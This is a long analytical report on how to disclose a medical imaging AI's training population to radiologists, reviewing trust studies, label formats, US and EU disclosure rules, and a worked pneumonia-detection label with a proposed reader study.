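Kelly, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable Model With Probabilistic Integrated Scoring for Mental Health Treatment Prediction*, designed the model so that clinicians could follow it from questions to scores to predictions. Its balanced accuracy on held-out patients was 0.79, which means that, averaged across the four treatments, it identified 79% of the patients who had received each one. The psychologists did not see this figure during the interviews. The figure also does not show whether the model did worse on particular groups, and the test set was too small to measure this reliably. It held 267 patients, a quarter of the 1,068, so a group that made up 5% of the test set would have about 13 patients.

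The psychologists wanted evidence that the model was valid. They would let it send clear cases to an interview, but several would not let it reject or diagnose anyone. These limits would prevent some of the harm from a biased model, but if it sent a patient towards the wrong treatment, the patient would still depend on the interviewer to notice the mistake.

The sessions used four invented patients, and all five psychologists began with a fairly positive view of AI, so it is unclear how much of their lack of concern came from knowing about the training data rather than from general goodwill. A radiologist who learns that a program was trained at her own hospital could reason similarly. She would have grounds to expect fewer problems with scanners and patient mix, but the program could still have learned her department's own errors.

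### What patients say would raise their trust

*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* reports experiments by Zhu, Stroud and colleagues that measured how much each item on a label reassured patients. The 340 US participants saw labels for an imaginary smartwatch and phone app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In the first experiment, each participant compared 16 pairs of labels, choosing from each pair the device they would trust more and the one they would be more likely to use.

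| Change to the label | Chance of being trusted | Chance of being used |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval mentioned | +19.3 points | +13.3 points |
| High instead of low performance | +16.6 | +14.9 |
| Oversight by the patient's clinician mentioned | +15.5 | +17.9 |
| Benefit over usual care mentioned | +14.1 | +15.6 |
| Patients opt in to data sharing instead of opting out | +9.0 | +10.9 |
| Endorsement by medical experts mentioned | +7.3 | +9.0 |
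| External instead of internal validation | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| Proactive instead of reactive safety checks | No significant change | No significant change |

No item described the training population. The closest was whether developers had validated the device on outside patients or only on patients from the original source. This item had the smallest significant effect, although external tests have revealed large drops in the performance of imaging models. The information that reassures patients is therefore a poor guide to what predicts errors. Zhu and colleagues suggest that patients found validation procedures too abstract, or that the wording of both versions implied that the device was good enough.

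High performance figures raised trust by 22.0 points among patients who were better at reading health information, compared with 11.1 points among those who were less good at it. Radiologists presumably resemble the first group.

In the second experiment, participants rated four labels one at a time. Mentioning regulatory approval lowered the odds of stronger agreement with "I would seek a second opinion" by 37%, and mentioning a clinician's oversight lowered them by 25%. Fewer second opinions would save time when the device was right, but its errors would be more likely to go unnoticed.

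The experiments can't show whether participants would follow or reject the device's results, because it never produced any. Someone might prefer the approved device and still ignore its alarm. Zhu and colleagues used an imaginary device partly for ethical reasons, since testing a real one this way would have meant giving some patients false performance figures.

### Radiologists observed at work

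Field research can show what clinicians do when nobody has asked them to evaluate an AI. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied radiologists using AI tools in three departments of a major US hospital. One department diagnosed breast cancer, another lung cancer, and the third assessed bone age, a measure of how mature a child's skeleton is.

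In all three departments, the AI's results often differed from the radiologist's first judgement and came without reasons, which made radiologists less certain. Those who diagnosed lung cancer were the only ones who regularly incorporated the results into their final decisions. They used what Lebovitz and colleagues call AI interrogation practices to relate the AI's claims to what they already knew, which took considerable effort when they were already overstretched. Radiologists in the other two departments regularly ignored the AI or accepted its results without much reflection.

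A training-data label would affect these habits differently. Radiologists who ignore the AI already avoid its errors but lose its correct results, so a warning could not help them. Those who accept its results without reflection need the warning most but are probably the least likely to apply it. The lung cancer radiologists might have used a label as one more reason to question a result, though they were already examining results that differed from their own view.

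Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish between two things a user may be unable to judge: the reasoning behind a particular result, and the quality of the tool, which a user would judge from its method, training data and performance. Their study concerns the reasoning behind results, while a label provides information only about the tool's quality. They also cite an argument that people with limited time might not understand a result even if they had all the data and logic behind it.

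The study describes how radiologists worked but does not establish that the lung cancer group made fewer errors. The journal received the paper in January 2020, so the tools were also older than those now on sale. Even so, the habit of ignoring AI is a reason to be cautious about the reader experiments, because participants in a study of AI know that its output matters to the researchers and may pay it more attention than they would at work.

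### Whether clinicians open the documents

The best available evidence on whether clinicians read product information concerns ordinary medical devices. Alexander, Thaker and colleagues (2011) held nine focus groups for the FDA with 77 practitioners in respiratory therapy, infusion therapy or wound care (*Medical Device Labeling for Health Care Practitioners Focus Group Study*). Three of nine prescribers in respiratory care said they read device labelling, which includes manuals and instructions.

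Nurses and therapists read labelling more thoroughly than prescribers did. Alexander and colleagues think this is because nurses and therapists have to pass the information on to colleagues. This is doubtful, because in their own data 85% of prescribers and 81% of nurses had a role in training others to use devices.

Practitioners were most likely to consult labelling when a device was unfamiliar, when it needed troubleshooting or when a patient's life could be at risk. None of these reasons would lead a radiologist to check the labelling of a familiar program that has just reported "no finding". All the groups ranked clinical studies and references as the least important sections, while warnings and contraindications (reasons not to use a device on a patient) were among the most important. Clinicians might therefore be more likely to notice that a group is under-represented if the manufacturer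 lists this as a warning instead of leaving it in a description of the data.

All the participants learned about labelling in training sessions, usually from the manufacturer's sales representative. Such a session could explain a model's training population to every radiologist in a department, although a sales representative has little incentive to dwell on gaps in that population. Keeping the information current would be harder, because prescribers did not expect the manufacturer to tell them directly about labelling changes. A radiologist might therefore not learn that a developer had retrained a model on different patients.

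These groups were small and included no radiologists. Practitioners described their own habits in front of colleagues, and FDA staff also watched the groups in Philadelphia, which would tend to make people overstate how much they read. An informal poll in *Medical Devices*, an article in the trade magazine PSQH, also suggests that staff read less than the groups reported. Most of those who answered on a patient-safety email list said that staff do not routinely read instructions for use. Some said that the instructions were too long and complicated, or that training or a short "cheat sheet" had replaced them.

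Practitioners in the focus groups wanted both short and full versions of the labelling. FDA's *Device Labeling Study* (2013) then sought the views of 590 practitioners on an abbreviated version. Favourable views would not show that practitioners open it during their work.

There seem to be no published figures, even self-reported ones, on how often radiologists open an AI program's instructions, model card or model facts label. The closest measurement is from Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' experiment, in which radiologists rarely opened the bar charts on their reading screen. They would probably pay even less attention to a document they had to find elsewhere.

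## Reviews of documents: label formats, disclosure rates and legal requirements

A radiologist can learn who was in an AI model's training population only if the developer has documented it, and the public documents for most medical AI products contain little about it. Researchers have proposed label formats that differ in what developers should report. A US rule requiring some developers to describe their training data ends on 28 December 2026, and it has hardly applied to radiology.

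### What each format covers

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2021) presented the datasheet, a list of questions for dataset creators to answer, in *Datasheets for Datasets*. Creators report whether the data identify subpopulations, such as age groups, and how large each one is. They also describe the equipment that collected the data, which for X-rays would mean the scanners. A datasheet describes data, so it does not include a model's error rates.

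Model cards focus more on testing. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues ask developers to report performance separately for groups of people, for instruments such as cameras, and for the conditions of use. They would like the same detail about the training data, but if a developer cannot publish it, they ask at least for the distribution of the relevant groups. A developer who met only this minimum would give a radiologist percentages by age and sex, which predict errors poorly.

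Mitchell and colleagues also want results for combined groups, such as older women. Such results would be relevant to the young Hispanic woman in the opening example. But if age, sex and ethnicity were independent in MIMIC-CXR, only about 250 of its 371,858 images would come from young Hispanic women (0.022 × 0.478 × 0.064 of the total). A test set containing a tenth of the images would include about 25 of these, and only some would come from patients who were ill. A developer could report a miss rate for this group on the card, but the estimate would be close to a guess.

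Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) designed the model facts label for clinicians, in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels*. Their example is a model from Duke University that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The label gives the place and dates of the training data and the frequency of sepsis among the test patients, but no breakdown by age, sex or race. It also warns that the developers neither trained nor tested the model on patients in intensive care, and that clinicians should not use it there without further evaluation. A table of percentages would not include that instruction.

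The Coalition for Health AI, an American group of health systems and technology companies, publishes a longer model card. It has one entry for the development data, others for known risks and biases, and a section for measured results, including fairness. The developer decides how much detail to put in each entry, so two complete cards could differ greatly in what they reveal about the training population.

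The STANDING Together recommendations address missing groups most directly. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues published them in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, with contributions from more than 350 people from 58 countries. Of the 29 recommendations, 18 cover how to document a dataset and 11 cover how to use one. Under these recommendations, a dataset's documentation should state which groups it contains, which are missing and why, and developers who build a model from the dataset should then check performance in the groups most at risk of harm.

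In the table, "broad heading" means that a developer could include the item under a more general request but doesn't have to.

| Format | Demographics | Scanners | Sites | Disease frequency | Performance by subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Yes | Yes, as collection equipment | Broad heading | Broad heading | No |
| Model card | Yes | Yes, as instruments | Broad heading | Broad heading | Yes, including combined groups |
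| Model facts label | Target patients only | No | Yes | Yes, for test patients | No |
| Coalition for Health AI model card | Broad heading | Broad heading | Broad heading | Broad heading | Yes, as fairness results |
| STANDING Together | Yes, including missing groups | Broad heading | Broad heading | Broad heading | Yes |

These formats cover disease frequency least well, and only the model facts label has a fixed line for it. Disease frequency explained the inflated score of the pneumonia model that Zech and colleagues trained on data from two hospitals. If the developers had reported it separately for each hospital, a purchaser would have had reason to doubt the combined AUC. The model facts label has no place for performance by subgroup, so a reader could not have learned from it that a model underdiagnosed young patients.

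Unlike these formats, the American College of Radiology's Transparent-AI programme is specific to radiology. It invites manufacturers of imaging AI to publish details of how they trained and tested their products, so that radiologists can compare the patients and scanners with their own. It began in 2023 with eight vendors. Because the programme is voluntary, a manufacturer can stay out to avoid revealing a gap in its data, and radiologists can't distinguish it from one that hasn't joined for other reasons.

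### What manufacturers publish

The FDA publishes a short summary of the evidence for most devices it authorizes, usually written by the manufacturer. Several teams have searched these summaries for facts about patients. They counted AI devices of every kind, but about three quarters of these are for radiology.

*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the summaries of 1,012 devices on 17 items about the model, its data and its performance. The average score was 3.3. Scores rose by 0.88 points after the FDA and its foreign counterparts published principles of good practice in 2021, which suggests that voluntary advice had a small effect.

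Other teams looked specifically for demographics, and their figures differ widely. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found no demographic information in 660 of 691 summaries (95.5%). Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, report that 28.7% gave sex-specific data and 23.2% addressed age groups. Part of the difference arises because Windecker and colleagues calculated these shares from the 505 devices, out of 903, whose summaries described a clinical study. The 145 devices with sex-specific data are 16% of the full set.

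An earlier count by Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024) falls between the two. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* found that race or ethnicity was reported for 3.6% of 692 devices, and the ages of the people studied for 18.4%.

Even these low figures overstate what a radiologist could learn about a training population, because the people in a clinical study are usually test patients. A summary could give the age and sex of everyone in the test set without describing the patients whose data trained the model. A purchaser could still compare local patients with the test patients, as the five radiology societies advise, but could not tell from the summary whether the training data included children.

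The little evidence available suggests that European products are no better documented. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) scored the transparency of public documents for 14 radiology products certified for sale in the European Union. The median score was 29.1%, with a range of 6.4% to 60.9%. The main gaps included information about training data and limits on where a hospital should use the product. Fourteen products are too few to describe the market, but they show that companies selling the same general kind of product can differ about tenfold in how much they disclose.

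These reviews all cover public documents, but a manufacturer may disclose more in the user manual or to a hospital that asks during a purchase. The figures therefore measure what someone can find before contacting the company. They probably matter most to small hospitals, which have less time to ask and less power to insist on an answer.

### The rule for health-record software

US regulation has required software developers to give hospitals some of this information, though mainly for tools outside radiology. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, certifies electronic health-record software. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. ONC's January 2024 rule, HTI-1, required developers of certified software to give users a set of facts, called source attributes, about the predictive tools they supplied,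 such as sepsis alerts and readmission risk scores.

The rule covered 31 attributes of a predictive tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the rule's removal. They included who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. For the training data, the regulation called for the criteria for including or excluding patients, how demographically representative the data were, and their relevance to the setting where clinicians would use the tool. It also called for measures of fairness. It didn't mention scanners or disease frequency, but it went further on exclusions than the model facts label that Mingels's clinicians liked most.

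The rule was less strict about where users would find the information. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), developers had to offer a plain-language description "via direct display, drill down, or link out", so a developer could comply with a link that took the clinician out of the record. The deadline was 31 December 2024. That month, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to use their new right by telling their managers and software developers to show them the source attributes.

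### How far the rule reached radiology

Whether HTI-1 covered a tool depended on who supplied it. According to ONC's guidance, a developer had to provide source attributes for any predictive tool it supplied as part of a certified product, even if another company had built the tool. The rule did not apply to a chest X-ray program that a hospital bought directly from its manufacturer and connected to its image archive, because the program was not part of a certified health record. If the health record's developer had included the same program in its certified product, the rule could have applied.

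HTI-1 did not exempt tools that were medical devices. In an article on Mondaq, a law firm concluded that the rule appeared to add requirements for some AI software that the FDA already regulated. But radiologists mostly use AI through image viewers and worklists, which hospitals often buy separately from the health record, so the program that labelled the young woman's X-ray "no finding" would probably not have needed source attributes.

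Radiologists will therefore lose little directly when the rule ends. Its end matters more for judging the case for labels, because the arguments that ONC and the hospitals made about training-data descriptions apply equally to imaging programs.

### Why ONC removed the requirement

ONC proposed the change on 29 December 2025 as part of HTI-5, a broad reduction of its certification programme. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports more than 6,400 public comments. ONC had planned to remove 34 of 60 certification criteria but removed only 14 after the comments. It kept the criterion on decision support but removed the parts about AI transparency. The National Law Review lists these as the duties to support source attributes, to let users see and modify them, and to manage the risks of predictive tools. The final rule appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's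 official journal, on 28 October 2026 and takes effect two months later.

According to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Comments on ASTP/ONC Health Care Technology Interoperability Proposed Rule* (2026), ONC asserted in the proposal that there was no publicly available evidence of better patient care. The agency said such evidence could include hospitals removing deficient or untested algorithms, or testing an algorithm on local data. The law firm Reed Smith adds that ONC cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

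The examples are well chosen, since a training-data description ought to influence both decisions. But the proposal came less than a year after the deadline for supplying the attributes. Few hospitals could have bought a tool, found a fault in it, traced the fault to the attributes and published the result in that time. A hospital that reads a description and decides against a product also has no reason to publish anything. Evidence would therefore probably be lacking whether or not the attributes had helped.

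ONC based its final rule partly on how much the attributes were used. Developers had told ONC that most clinical users did not engage with the attributes, the National Law Review reports. This fits what clinicians say about product documents in general, but the developers had an interest in the outcome because they bore the cost of the requirement.

Nonalgorithmic lists two further reasons: the burden of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The government expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion, but this total doesn't show what the descriptions of AI tools cost.

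The argument about discrimination is weaker than it looks. ONC's 2024 leaflet presented the source attributes as information that could help clinicians comply with the nondiscrimination requirements. Under those requirements, hospitals must still make reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk of discrimination from the decision tools they use, but ONC has removed one means of doing so.

### What hospitals objected to

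The hospitals mainly replied that ONC had looked at the wrong readers. The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other organisations, wrote that its members used the attributes when buying and installing AI tools. It called the criterion one of the few transparency standards that gave them such information. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters opposed the removal, some arguing that the real readers were the teams responsible for purchasing, governance and safety.

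If that is right, the small number of clinicians who opened the attributes during care is a poor measure of their value. But the association did not say how many hospitals had changed a decision, or give an example. It based its claim on reports from its members, as ONC did on reports from developers.

The objection most relevant to training populations came from the Minnesota Department of Health, which compared the attributes to a nutrition label. It warned that health-care providers might be unable to evaluate a tool properly without information such as the demographics of its training data. Tests of imaging models only partly support this warning, because demographics can show that a group is missing from the training data but not how often a model errs.

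In other comments, hospitals and clinicians objected that the change moved the burden of vetting AI onto them, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC doesn't expect hospitals to pay less in return. Its economic analysis assumes that developers will invest their savings in new technology instead of lowering their prices, as Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) points out.

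Hospitals could easily spend more time vetting a model than its developer would spend disclosing its training data. Suppose that a developer needs 40 hours to describe the data, and that each of 200 hospitals needs 5 hours to get the same facts by letter and telephone. The hospitals would spend 1,000 hours in total to save the developer 40, and the developer would also have to answer 200 enquiries. Disclosure would take more time only if fewer than eight hospitals wanted the facts. These figures are invented, but the same pattern will hold for any fact that many buyers need and one seller already has.

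Developers may continue to provide the attributes voluntarily. ONC argues more generally that no one has to remove a software function just because it is no longer required. This is only partly reassuring for training data, because the description has to change whenever the developer retrains the model. The software could keep displaying a description for years after it went out of date.

Hospitals can also require disclosure in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends asking for the 31 attributes at purchase and with every update. The Coalition for Health AI designed its model card with HTI-1 in mind, so hospitals can attach that form to the contract. A contract could also cover stand-alone radiology programs, which the federal rule did not. Large hospital groups will find these terms easier to negotiate than small ones, because losing a single rural customer would cost a developer little.

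ONC said it might revisit AI oversight in future rules, including its next one, HTI-6. Legal 500 expected that HTI-6 could be proposed before the end of 2026.

### FDA guidance on device labelling

The FDA is the main US authority for most radiology AI. Congress has exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, but not software that analyses medical images. The FDA can therefore examine a program's training data before the program goes on sale, but this doesn't determine what the agency lets the public or radiologists see.

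In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It recommends that labelling describe the data behind the model, its performance and its known limitations, and it includes a sample model card that manufacturers can adapt. It also recommends that the file manufacturers send to the FDA include an analysis of performance by subgroup, including sex, age, hospital site and imaging equipment. If manufacturers followed this advice and published the results, radiologists would have most of the information listed in the table of formats.

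FDA guidance, draft or final, does not bind manufacturers. A company may show that its device is safe and effective by another method, and a company that completes the subgroup analysis for the regulator may leave it out of the manual. The transparency principles that the FDA shares with Canada and Britain are also voluntary.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires disclosure of some of this information, but the requirement does not yet apply to medical devices. The Act treats a medical device that uses AI as high-risk if an independent body must assess the device before sale, as is the case for most radiology software. Under Article 13, the instructions for use of a high-risk system must state its purpose, its accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm.

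Two further items in the Act concern patient groups, and both apply only "when appropriate": the system's performance on the specific groups it is meant for, and relevant information about the training, validation and test data. A manufacturer could argue that a breakdown by age was not appropriate for its product, and regulators and courts have yet to decide how far that argument holds. Still, the Act sensibly lists measured performance by group as a separate item and does not treat a description of the data as a substitute for it.

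The Act also regulates the training data themselves. Article 10 requires them to be sufficiently representative and to take account of the geographical setting where people will use the system. This should reduce the gaps that a label would have to report, so a hospital could benefit even if no one there reads the label. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, a term the Act uses.

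These duties were to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the EU has postponed them to 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. Existing EU device law still applies, and it requires instructions to name the patients a device is intended for but not to describe the patients its model was trained on. The manufacturer of a program trained on a collection like MIMIC-CXR could truthfully name everyone aged 18 or over as the target group, and radiologists couldn't tell from the instructions how few of the training patients were young.

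## Designing and testing a training-data label for radiologists

Developers and hospitals are still largely free to choose what a radiologist sees about an AI program's training population. The best content and timing depend on who will use the label.

### Who the label is for

A purchasing committee can do the most with a label because its decision affects every later patient. The committee can decline the program, test it, or switch it off for a patient group on which the program performs poorly. It also has time to read a long document and question the manufacturer.

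Staff may not remember a label's figures from a training session. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, gave 2,305 UK adults figures on the benefits and harms of a flu vaccine or of antibiotics for ear infections. About six weeks later, those who returned answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly from memory. Radiologists would have more reason to remember figures about a program they use every day, but staff training is still better suited to general lessons, such as the difference between a group's share of the training data and the program's error rate for that group.

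Radiologists at the workstation have the least time to read a label. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied a program that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, in everyday use at a large US health system. When the program detected a clot, it displayed an orange alert with a preview image. The median radiologist moved the cursor over the preview in 32% of these alerts. Radiologists would probably pay less attention to a label that never changes than to an alert about a possible clot.

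When the program found no clot, it displayed only a grey indicator. Radiologists agreed with 97% of these negative results, compared with 84% of the alerts. They were probably right to accept most of the negative results, since only about one scan in ten showed a clot. But radiologists would have to notice a warning about missed disease while reading these same results, when they have the least reason to stop.

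The committee therefore needs the full test results, while the radiologist needs a line or two about the patient on her screen.

### A worked label

Suppose a developer trains a chest X-ray program to detect pneumonia, and 6% of the training patients are over 80. The developer then tests the program on 3,200 other patients, 200 of them over 80. The percentages in brackets include 95% confidence intervals.

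| | Over 80 | 80 or under |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training patients | 6% | 94% |
| Test patients with pneumonia | 40 | 300 |
| Of these, the program found | 30 (75%, interval 60% to 86%) | 270 (90%, interval 86% to 93%) |
| Test patients without pneumonia | 160 | 2,700 |
| Of these, the program cleared | 144 (90%, interval 84% to 94%) | 2,430 (90%, interval 89% to 91%) |
| "No finding" results that were wrong | 10 of 154 (6.5%) | 30 of 2,460 (1.2%) |

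The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works better than the simplest method when numbers are small. For a measured share *p* among *n* patients, with *z* = 1.96, the limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *p* = 0.75 and *n* = 40, this gives (0.798 ± 0.143) / 1.096, or about 60% to 86%.

A radiologist who reads only "6% of training patients were over 80" learns that the program was trained on relatively few older patients, but not how well it detects disease in them. It could still find 95% of pneumonias in patients over 80.

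She can conclude from the test results that this program probably misses more disease in patients over 80 and raises false alarms at about the same rate in both groups, so she has more reason to doubt a "no finding" than a flag. Brady and colleagues consider predictive values, such as those in the last row of the table, more relevant to radiologists than sensitivity and specificity.

Predictive values depend on how common the disease is. If the program were as sensitive in patients over 80 as in younger patients, 2.7% of its "no finding" results for them would still be wrong, because pneumonia is twice as common among the older test patients. At a hospital where only 5% of patients over 80 have pneumonia, the share of wrong "no finding" results for this group would fall from 6.5% to about 1.4%. A hospital should therefore recalculate this row using how common the disease is among its own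 patients before showing it to radiologists.

In the test, the program missed 25% of pneumonias in patients over 80, but only 40 ill patients were in that age group, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 40%. In the earlier cancer example, a program stopped helping once it missed about 27% of cancers. If the same were true here, the test could not show whether the program helps older patients or harms them. At a hospital with 500 pneumonias a year in this group, the program might miss anywhere from 70 to 200 of them. Before buying the program, the committee can ask the developer to test it on about 290 ill patients over 80, which would narrow the range to about five percentage points either side of the estimate.

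If the developer neither trained nor tested the program on children, the developer should say so on the label and tell users not to rely on the program for children.

### What drug facts boxes suggest

The worked label resembles the Drug Facts Box, a one-page table of a drug's benefits and harms developed by Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin. In Brick and colleagues' experiment, half of the participants read a similar table and half read the same facts as text. With the facts in front of them, table readers answered 79.6% of questions correctly and text readers 69.7%. The two groups didn't differ significantly in their trust in the information or in their decisions. The treatment would be recommended to a relative by 63.4% of table readers and 61.3% of text readers. The result shows that people can understand the facts better without deciding differently. It doesn't count against the table,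 because neither choice was clearly right.

In other trials, people given a Drug Facts Box made more informed treatment choices than people given standard drug information, according to *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a review that Woloshin co-wrote. But Brick and colleagues point out that most earlier studies compared fact boxes with material that had different content. The better decisions may have come from the added figures, not the layout. If so, a developer would help radiologists more by replacing a head count with error rates than by putting the head count in a neater table.

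Extra explanation can make a label harder to understand. Kelly, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2022) tested leaflets for an invented drug on 1,119 US adults with arthritis and related conditions (*Effects of additional context information in prescription drug information sheets on comprehension*). Those whose leaflet had more text explaining the warnings and side effects understood the side effects less well. In a trial with 311 women (*Public Understanding of Risk and Benefit of Mifepristone*), participants scored 6.34 for comprehension with a summary built around the facts needed for a decision, compared with 5.40 with the FDA's text.

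Rates "out of 100" also misled some participants in Brick and colleagues' experiment. Of those who left comments, 7.9% thought 100 was the number of people studied and considered it too small. On a label for radiologists, overestimating the number of patients would be more dangerous. Radiologists who read "The program finds 75 of every 100 pneumonias" could think it was tested on at least 100 patients with pneumonia when there were only 40. The label should therefore give the actual counts.

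### Matching the label to the patient

A fixed page doesn't interrupt radiologists, but they have to remember it when they have an older patient. The program could instead show the figures only for patients over 80. Since the main problem is missed disease, it could limit the alert further to "no finding" results.

Even this narrow alert would usually appear beside a correct result. In the worked example, there would be 154 alerts for 10 missed pneumonias, or about 15 per miss. At the hospital where 5% of patients over 80 have pneumonia, there would be about 69 per miss.

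Clinicians already dismiss most alerts of other kinds. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The median clinician accepted 19% of reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and almost none of the warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. If the first effect compounds, two more reminders per visit would cut acceptance roughly in half (0.7² = 0.49). These are correlations, and clinicians who received many reminders may have differed in other ways.

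Acceptance of new reminders did not decline in the months after they were introduced. This suggests that clinicians respond less because they get too many alerts, rather than because a particular alert has become familiar. A hospital might therefore improve responses more by removing other alerts than by redesigning this one. However, *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that clinicians at two large US medical centres overrode 83.3% of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013, although a growing number of alerts might explain the increase.

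Overriding an alert can be correct. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that the alert may be a duplicate, or the clinician may have a good reason to act differently. A radiologist who dismissed all 154 alerts in the worked example would be right 144 times but wrong about the 10 patients with pneumonia, so the useful measure is how many of those 10 cases she finds.

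Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, offer a more general rule for when to show extra information. For a case with features *x*, let *r*₀(*x*) be the expected harm from a person's errors without the information, and *r*₁(*x*) the expected harm with it. The value of the information is

VoI(*x*) = *r*₀(*x*) − *r*₁(*x*).

A program should show the information only where this value is positive. If it can show the information for only a limited share of cases, it should choose those with the highest values.

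Researchers tested the rule on earlier decisions about whether emails were fraudulent, where the extra information was an AI's advice. People were right about 79% of the time without advice and 76% with advice on every email. With advice limited to the roughly 30% of emails where it seemed most helpful, accuracy was about 81%. A developer can't apply the rule to a training-data label yet, because estimating *r*₁ requires readings by radiologists who have seen such a label.

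Age is also only one way a patient can differ from the training population. Software called an out-of-distribution detector compares the image itself with the training images. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) tested three detectors on a skin-lesion model whose accuracy fell from 92% on familiar data to 74% on another collection of skin images. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detectors flagged only 10% to 26% of images from the other collection. Two of them flagged at least 95% of photographs of faces, but users would have no reason to submit those to a skin-lesion program. If detectors for X-rays behave similarly, they would miss the subtle differences between hospitals or patients that a radiologist most needs to know about.

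An alert based on age or another recorded trait fails when that trait is missing from the record. Brady and colleagues warn that the descriptive information stored with medical images may have gaps. If the program shows no alert because the patient's age isn't recorded, the radiologist may assume the patient is in a group the model serves well. The program should display "age unknown" instead.

Broad categories can also mislead. Suppose the program found 20 of 24 pneumonias in patients aged 81 to 90 (83%) and 10 of 16 in patients over 90 (63%). The label's 75% combines the two groups, so it is too low for the first and too high for the second. Finer categories wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the numbers are so small that the difference between the groups could easily be chance.

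### When the label appears

If a label appears before the radiologist reads the image, she can search an older patient's lungs more carefully from the start. If it appears after she has recorded her own diagnosis, it can only prompt a second look, but the AI's answer can't have influenced her first reading. A hospital could use both timings by marking patients from poorly served groups on the worklist and showing the figures later, beside the AI result.

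This order may need little change to the workflow. In Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' study, the median radiologist had opened the scan before the AI alert arrived in 99.7% of cases. But a radiologist who has opened a scan may not yet have reached a diagnosis, so the software would still have to prompt for one.

A third option is to let radiologists ask for the label. Giacchetta and colleagues recruited 545 people for two live studies. In the one on fraudulent emails, participants followed 96% of the advice they had requested and 85% of the advice that appeared without a request. A radiologist might likewise take a label more seriously if she had asked for it. However, she has no reason to ask when she suspects nothing, which is when a false "no finding" is most dangerous.

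### How a label could do harm

A label can reassure radiologists when it should not. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians judged an AI's outlines of diseased areas on MRI scans. When they could also see the AI's uncertainty, they rated their trust at 3.8 out of 5 instead of 3.2 and finished about seven seconds sooner, which is an improvement only when the outlines are right.

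The dataset-shift study also showed 192 lay participants a score for how closely each input matched the model's training data. High scores affected their trust more than low scores did. If radiologists react similarly, the 90% in the example label could lower their caution about younger patients more than the 75% raises it about older ones.

The opposite danger is that radiologists distrust all of the program's output. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested whether looking for faults in an AI system would help people learn when to rely on it. The 234 participants relied on the AI less afterwards, but not more appropriately. The researchers think early exposure to the system's weaknesses may have caused this.

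Even radiologists who doubt an AI only on cases unlike its training data may doubt its correct predictions as well as its wrong ones. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) reports that people predicting whether defendants would reoffend agreed with an AI less often on such cases. In one of the two datasets, they agreed less with both its correct and its wrong predictions.

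A label could also encourage hospitals to treat everyone in a group alike. If a hospital ordered a CT scan for every patient over 80 with a "no finding", it would scan 154 of the test patients to find at most 10 pneumonias. At least 144 would receive radiation, and perhaps further tests, for no benefit. The rule would also treat patients of 79 and 81 differently even if their X-rays were identical. A rule based on race would be even harder to defend, because patients would receive different care due to a fault in the program. A second look at the image burdens patients less than a scan, so a label should recommend that first.

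### A reader study

To find out whether a label helps, researchers could randomly assign radiologists to four groups that read the same X-rays with the same AI results.

| Group | Additional information |
|---|---|
| No label | None |
| Composition | "6% of training patients were over 80", on a fixed page |
| Subgroup performance | The test results for each age group, on a fixed page |
| Case-matched alert | The test results for patients over 80, shown only with those patients |

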